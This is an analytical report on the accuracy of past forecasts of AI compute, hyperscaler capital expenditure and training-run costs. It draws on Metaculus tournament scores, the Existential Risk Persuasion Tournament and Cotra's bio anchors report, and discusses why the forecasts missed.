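| Technology and communications in the S&P 500, January 2022 (%) | 37.7 | 39.2 | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| Software and information services in US GDP, third quarter of 2022 (%) | 3.16 | 3.29 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Price of IGM, February 2023 (2019 $) | 391 | 461 | 537 | 281 |
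| Alphabet's market value, February 2023 ($ trillion) | 1.54 | 1.84 | 2.20 | 1.05 |

The forecasts made a few months ahead did well. The two forecasts of share prices in February 2023, made 22 months ahead, were 64% and 75% too high. Both had a log score of −1.07, which means they put less than half as much probability density on the actual price as a flat forecast would have. The two misses are little more informative than one, since the same fall in technology shares caused both and Alphabet was among the fund's main holdings.

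Alphabet's result of $1.05 trillion is very probably in 2020 dollars, so it isn't directly comparable with a stock chart. The company was worth about $1.2 trillion on that date, and US consumer prices had risen by about 15% since the end of 2020 (1.21 ÷ 1.155 ≈ 1.05). A related question from the same period, Metaculus' *What will Alphabet Inc.'s market capitalisation be at market close on 2026-12-14* (2020), specifies 2020 dollars in its title.

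Some forecasters may have overlooked this, but the forecast was still too high, because even $1.2 trillion is far below the lower quartile of $1.54 trillion. Alphabet was worth about $1.46 trillion when forecasting closed in April 2021, so the median implied growth of at least 13% a year, which was optimistic for a company of that size, whatever happened in AI.

Share prices are a poor measure of AI spending because they reflect what investors will pay for all of a company's future profits, and most of Alphabet's profits, for example, came from advertising. Share prices also depend heavily on interest rates. In the simplest valuation formula, a company is worth its annual profit divided by the gap between the return investors demand and the rate at which profits grow. If profits grow 4% a year and investors demand 7%, the company is worth 33 times its profit. If they demand 8%, it is worth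 25 times, a quarter less, even though the business hasn't changed. Central banks raised rates sharply in 2022, and technology shares fell.

Spending on data centers rose in 2022 while Alphabet's shares fell, so the share price was a misleading measure of investment that year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a series for the largest cloud companies, shows spending rising from $131 billion in 2021 to $159 billion in 2022. More spending can even lower a share price if investors doubt that it will pay off.

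The stand-in, Alphabet's market capitalisation, later moved in the opposite direction. On February 19, 2023, five days after the date of the tournament question, PhilippSchoenegger (2023) asked about a further fall, in *Will Alphabet’s (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025*. The 89 forecasters' final probability was 0.1%, and the question resolved No. On the sister question for December 14, 2026, which closed to forecasts in February 2025, the median from 128 forecasters was $3.02 trillion, with quartiles of $2.24 trillion and $4.26 trillion. Prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2020, so the median is equivalent to over $3.8 trillion today.

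### Nvidia's guidance and developers' revenue

Later questions measured AI spending more directly. Metaculus' *What will be NVIDIA's forward guidance in their Q2 FY2026 earnings release* (2025) was open from August 8 to August 26, 2025. Guidance is a company's forecast of its next quarter's results. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from data-center chips, so its revenue forecast is in effect an estimate of what customers will soon spend on AI hardware. Interest rates hardly affect that forecast from month to month.

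Nvidia's guidance has limits too. Forecasters were less than three weeks from the announcement, so a good forecast would show that they followed the industry closely, not that they could predict an investment boom. Guidance also excludes spending on buildings, power and other companies' chips. Metaculus was still asking about share prices at the same time, with one question on Nvidia's market value and others on whether its shares would beat Microsoft's and Apple's over two-week periods.

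Revenue questions are about whether the investment pays off. IY (2025) asked about 2027 in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B*, part of the *AI 2027* series. In October 2025 the 141 forecasters gave it a 54% chance. Including DeepMind makes the question awkward, because it belongs to Alphabet and sells most of its work through Google's products. Revenue of $100 billion would be large for a developer like OpenAI or Anthropic, but small compared with the spending it has to justify. It is about a seventh of what four big technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

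By June 2026 Metaculus also had a question on whether the top two AI labs would have combined annualized revenue of more than $1 trillion in 2030, in 2026 dollars. The forecast was 70%, but only nine people had contributed to it. If two developers each had revenue of $100 billion in 2027, their revenue would need to grow about 1.7× a year to reach that level in 2030, roughly as fast as the cloud companies' spending has grown.

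### What companies actually spent

Capital expenditure is the most direct public measure of the buildout, though it includes offices and Amazon's warehouses as well as AI data centers. Some companies include finance leases in the capital expenditure they announce and others don't. Under a finance lease, a company takes on a long-term asset such as a data center and pays for it over time, much as if it had borrowed to buy it. To make the companies comparable, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds up cash purchases and new finance leases from the official filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. On this measure, their combined spending has grown by about 70% a year since mid-2023 and came to nearly $500 billion in 2025.

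Announced figures for the first four companies give lower totals. Greg Jensen, in *How We’re Processing AI’s More Dangerous Phase*, put the 2025 total at $410 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of their 2024 total, which was therefore about $250 billion. Vanguard's series is within 4% of both totals, so it is a fair guide to the earlier years.

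| Year | Vanguard's series, billions of dollars | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | |
| 2023 | 154 | |
| 2024 | 241 | about 250 |
| 2025 | 416 | 410 |
| 2026 | 777 (partly projected) | 720–740 (company guidance) |

Spending fell slightly in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and then rose fivefold in three years. Even if the tournament had asked directly about capital expenditure up to February 2023, the question would have resolved before the boom began, and a forecaster who predicted the boom would have lost points.

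The companies themselves underestimated their 2026 spending. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the four companies' combined forecasts for the year at $650 billion. By July their guidance was $720 billion to $745 billion. In October Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so the guidance leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as they spent in the third quarter.

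Simple extrapolation did better. Epoch calculated that its five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued, though it noted that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. Oracle would have to spend only $30 billion to $50 billion for the total to reach $770 billion if the other four companies meet their October guidance. This comparison is approximate because the companies' guidance doesn't use Epoch's definition of spending.

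Analysts expect spending to stop growing soon. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. If spending instead grew 70% a year from 2026, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030. That seems more than a handful of companies could afford, but levelling off after 2027 would be a very abrupt end to a trend that analysts have already underestimated once.

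Metaculus seems to have asked about capital expenditure directly only after most of this growth. From January 12 to March 13, 2026, it ran a forecasting contest with Bridgewater, the investment firm where Jensen works. The contest's preview included a question on the combined capital expenditure that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon would report for the fourth quarter of 2025. That quarter had already ended, and large technology companies usually publish their results within about five weeks, so the question tested how well forecasters could anticipate earnings reports. The total also combines figures that the companies define differently, and because it excludes Meta, it isn't comparable with the four-company totals.

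## How accurate the compute forecasts were

Forecasters in the Forecasting AI Progress tournament mostly overestimated growth in compute. On the few later questions with both a forecast and a result, Metaculus users underestimated it. Both patterns are based on far fewer independent outcomes than there were questions.

### The tournament's scores

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the tournament's questions and published Prieto's analysis of the results. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto scored the Metaculus prediction at each question's close and found a mean log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. On average, the tournament forecasts put about 1.6 times as much probability density on the actual result as a flat forecast would have, compared with 4.5 times for the whole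 site.

A few extreme scores affect the tournament's mean, which rises to 0.93 without the two very poor forecasts of graphics card performance per dollar. Two forecasts about the video game Montezuma's Revenge scored 6.82 and 5.34, largely because the results were at the very bottom of the allowed range. The median of 0.87 is more reliable because extreme scores affect it less. Both forecasts of the largest training run also scored 0.87.

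Mühlbacher thought the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair because many tournament questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual on Metaculus. The forecasts Prieto scored were therefore made with less information. Mühlbacher suggested averaging each score over the life of the question, though he expected the overall picture to be similar. Prieto agreed that the time horizon was an important caveat and said he hadn't checked how far ahead other questions close. In his spreadsheet, 32 of the 69 questions closed more than a year ahead.

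About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a flat forecast. For comparison, someone who knows the exact odds in Mühlbacher's dice example beats a flat forecast only 67% of the time. Prieto replied that forecasters who have a better starting point than a flat distribution should have to beat that starting point instead. He had assumed that no better one existed for these questions. That assumption is doubtful for training compute, because anyone could start from the current record, which can't fall, and apply a historical growth rate.

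Prieto also found no relationship between accuracy and horizon within the tournament, but his 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to 0.002 points per day, or about 0.7 points per year in either direction. That is as large as the mean score, so a long horizon could still have reduced accuracy a great deal.

The forecasters on Metaculus's earlier AI subdomain did better, with a mean of 1.766, but only 11 of their numeric questions had resolved.

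### How Prieto tested for bias

For each question, Prieto calculated where the result fell in the crowd's forecast, as a percentile. A result at the 20th percentile means the crowd had put a 20% chance on that value or a lower one. If forecasts have no bias and the right amount of spread, the results should fall evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth of them below the 10th and half below the 50th. Prieto reversed the scale for measures where a lower number means faster progress, so a high percentile always meant AI had progressed faster than the crowd expected.

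He then applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the actual distribution of percentiles and an even one. That gap is about 13 percentage points, based on the rounded figures in his spreadsheet. For 69 independent results, it would have to exceed about 16 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test gave no evidence of bias overall.

The pooled test can miss biases that run in opposite directions, and averages from the spreadsheet show that this happened:

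| Category | Questions | Average percentile of the results |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | 32 | 63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 |
| Compute | 10 | 24 |
| Research papers | 17 | 23 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of papers. In Prieto's comparison of the categories, the 95% confidence interval for benchmarks didn't overlap with those for compute or papers, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. Prieto also ran a regression on category, which gave significantly lower percentiles for compute, papers and economic indicators than for benchmarks. Both methods treat every question as independent, which is a serious problem for compute.

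In Prieto's spreadsheet, 14 results fell below the forecast's 10th percentile and 24 fell between the 10th and the 50th. This doesn't support his statement that when a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to be in the lower of those two ranges. Large overestimates were still about twice as common as they should have been, since well-calibrated forecasts would have put only about seven results below the 10th percentile.

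### The ten compute forecasts

The table groups the ten compute forecasts by what they measured, with the earliest date first in each row.

| Quantity | Percentiles of the results | Log scores |
|---|---|---|
| Combined speed of the TOP500 | 20, 7, 22 | −0.10, 0.88, 1.71 |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 28 | 1.31 |
| Largest training run | 12, 29 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Graphics card performance per dollar | 0, 0 | −8.07, −5.67 |
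| US share of the TOP500 | 55, 69 | 0.82, 1.41 |

The US share forecast is about where computers are located. The other eight forecasts are all about growth or price-performance, and all eight results were below the median. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all eight falling below it would be 1 in 256.

The eight forecasts aren't independent, though. Three are for the same index, and another is for the fastest supercomputer, which is part of that index. Together they cover only three separate quantities: supercomputer speed, the largest training run and graphics card prices. Three independent results would all fall below the median by chance one time in eight. Forecasters had also finished all ten forecasts by about April 2021, before any results came in, so they couldn't use the first miss to correct later forecasts.

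The spreadsheet has an error in the row for January 2022. The largest training run was between the forecast's lower quartile and its median, so its percentile must be between 25 and 50, but the spreadsheet gives 12. A bell curve fitted to the quartiles on a logarithmic scale gives about 43, so the 12 may be a typo for 42. The percentile for the combined speed for November 2022 is also slightly too low, at 22, although the result was above the lower quartile. Correcting both raises the average percentile for the eight growth forecasts from about 15 to about 20. The results still fall below the median, but the forecasts of training compute look less biased than they do in Prieto's figures.

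### Two broader reviews

Prieto cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. The reviewer used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. On 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions were independent, so few would happen only 2.5% of the time.

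The forecasts on the 16 numeric questions with clear implications for the pace or safety of AI showed no such bias. Eight results fell on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the other. But these forecasts were overconfident, as only two results fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have. The tournament's compute forecasts did better on this measure, with six of ten results inside the middle half.

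In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis by Mühlbacher and two colleagues in response to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. The claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237 for a subset of yes-or-no questions, where answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The analysis covered all 152 resolved AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numeric. On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182. In a simulation, even perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, because some questions have close to even odds.

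For numeric questions they used the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge o\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here the question's range runs from 0 to 1, $o$ is the outcome, $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and the second term is 1 when $x$ is at least $o$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The community prediction scored 0.096, the Metaculus prediction 0.103, and a flat forecast 0.172.

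These results look better than Prieto's partly because CRPS is more forgiving than the log score. A forecaster who is certain of a value that is wrong by a tenth of the range gets a CRPS of 0.1, which is better than the flat forecast's average, but a log score of minus infinity. Mühlbacher acknowledged that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst numeric AI questions. The Metaculus prediction made this worse by pushing forecasts further toward the extremes.

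The analysis provides little evidence about the accuracy of compute forecasts in particular, because its 152 questions also cover legislation, company strategy and the popularity of research fields. It also includes the tournament's resolved questions, so it doesn't independently confirm Prieto's results.

### Did the bias reverse after 2022?

Only two of the later numeric results on compute and its cost can be compared with a forecast. The first result in Metaculus's question on the most expensive training run, almost certainly for 2023, was 39% above the crowd's median. The result for the largest training cluster was 82% above the median, assuming the forecast and the result are for the same year. The later results of 321,000 petaFLOP/s-days and 200,000 chips have no matching forecast, and Metaculus annulled the question about a US government finding on 10²⁶ FLOP.

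All eight tournament outcomes fell below the median, and both later outcomes were above it. If all ten were independent, the probability of the only two high results both falling in the later group by chance would be 1 in 45. But both later results probably describe the same model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so there is only one independent outcome after the tournament, compared with three during it. The probability of the one high result among these four being the later one by chance is 1 in 4. Even if every later outcome were above the median, there would need to be at least three independent ones to reach the usual 5% significance level.

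A fair comparison would also use forecasts made equally far ahead. Metaculus opened the two later questions in June and August 2023, so forecasters were at most about six months from the end of that year, whereas the tournament's forecasts looked between four months and about two years ahead. The shorter horizon should have made the later forecasts more accurate, so their errors are more surprising.

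If GPT-4 had counted toward the February 2023 result, the tournament's two forecasts of the largest training run would have missed in opposite directions, and the earlier pattern would have depended on the forecasts for supercomputers and graphics cards. The evidence that Metaculus forecasts had a consistent bias is therefore weak, and so is the evidence that this bias later reversed.

### The Persuasion Tournament and Cotra's report

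Forecasts made outside Metaculus have a longer fixed horizon. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with exceptional accuracy records) and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters' median forecast of developers' spending on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million.

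Both groups also expected spending to grow slowly. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply growth of 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' imply 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's default range in 2023 was 34% to 91%.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had made a very different assumption in a 2020 report, that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. The report used comparisons with biology to estimate when AI might transform the economy. According to Hadshar, Cotra's figure was in 2020 dollars and included unreleased models, which she thought could be two to eight times larger than the published ones.

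Comparing these forecasts with later estimates requires a consistent measure of cost. Cotra used the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. The Persuasion Tournament's forecasters cited a cost of $4.6 million for GPT-3. That implies about $2.20 per hour for a V100 running at a third of its peak speed, so they probably had rental prices in mind too. At rental prices, Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already cost $192 million by the end of 2023. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $400 million in 2020 dollars. The estimate is the same whether it uses rental prices or hardware depreciation plus electricity.

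| Forecast | Millions of dollars | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, end of 2024 | 35 | at least 192 | at least 5.5 times too low |
| Experts, end of 2024 | 60 | at least 192 | at least 3.2 times too low |
| Cotra, 2025 | 1,000 | about 400 | about 2.5 times too high |

Cotra was closer, even though she made her forecast two years earlier and for a later date. If developers trained larger models in secret, her error was even smaller. The superforecasters' figure was too low by any measure, since the lowest estimate for GPT-4, trained in 2022, is $40 million.

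Their upper estimates were too low as well. The median of their 95th percentiles was $70 million for 2024 and $250 million for 2030. Grok 4, released in 2025, cost about twice the 2030 figure.

Hadshar reached a similar conclusion in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, first drafted in early 2023. She thought Cotra's estimates were a bit too high and the tournament forecasters' were much too low, and she guessed $650 million for 2025. She was working with the Forecasting Research Institute at the time, so any bias would probably have favored its forecasters.

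*What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close. However, she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and later estimates put the gain at about 3 times. Her central date for transformative AI, around 2050, now looks far too late, mostly because she underestimated these gains.

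### Why the forecasts missed

**Supply shocks** explain the worst errors, which were in the two graphics card forecasts. Prieto regards the shocks as temporary. Without those two forecasts, the average log score for compute rises from −0.60 to 0.97, better than for the tournament as a whole. But the shocks don't explain why the other six forecasts of growth were too high.

Prieto suggests that forecasters in the tournament overestimated the number of papers on language processing because they expected exponential growth to continue. For training costs, ignoring the growth trend was the bigger mistake. Some Persuasion Tournament forecasters thought costs had stayed at around $10 million, but two and a half years of growth at Epoch AI's historical rate of 3.1× a year would have raised that to about $170 million by the end of 2024. The same calculation from GPT-3's $4.6 million in mid-2020 gives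 about $740 million, so the result depends heavily on the starting point.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* also supports simple extrapolation. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did worse than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and the group's median did no better than the algorithm. On average, superforecasters gave a probability of only 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

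Secrecy greatly affected the accuracy of forecasts in 2022. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4 by August, two months before the Persuasion Tournament ended, but one team of forecasters still expected it to be about the size of Chinchilla, a much smaller DeepMind model. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the errors, though. A commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out that Microsoft had publicly invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as compute.

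Bad data also made some forecasts less accurate. On a question about hardware prices, five of one team's eight forecasters relied on outdated figures, mostly from an old Wikipedia article. The superforecasters' median for 2024 corresponds to about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, while Epoch AI's estimate in 2023 was already 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times as much.

Small crowds don't explain the tournament's errors. Prieto found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100. The largest crowd on a compute question, 91 people, scored −0.10, and the worst score came from a crowd of 74. Crowd size may matter more for the later questions, because only seven people made the cluster forecast and 17 made the cost forecast.

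The best explanation for the low cost forecasts is that forecasters **underestimated companies' willingness to spend**. Some in the Persuasion Tournament wrote that "easy money" might be over, that companies were cutting budgets and that researchers had been showing off. Others correctly argued that competition between rich companies would push spending up. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware in the most expensive AI supercomputer cost over $7 billion in June 2025, up from $200 million three years earlier. The $200 million figure is probably too low, because Epoch's cost study put GPT-4's hardware at $800 million, but even from $800 million the increase is almost ninefold.

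Developers put only part of that money into their largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that the research budget was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have predicted OpenAI's budget correctly and still overestimated its largest run, which may partly explain why Cotra's $1 billion was too high.
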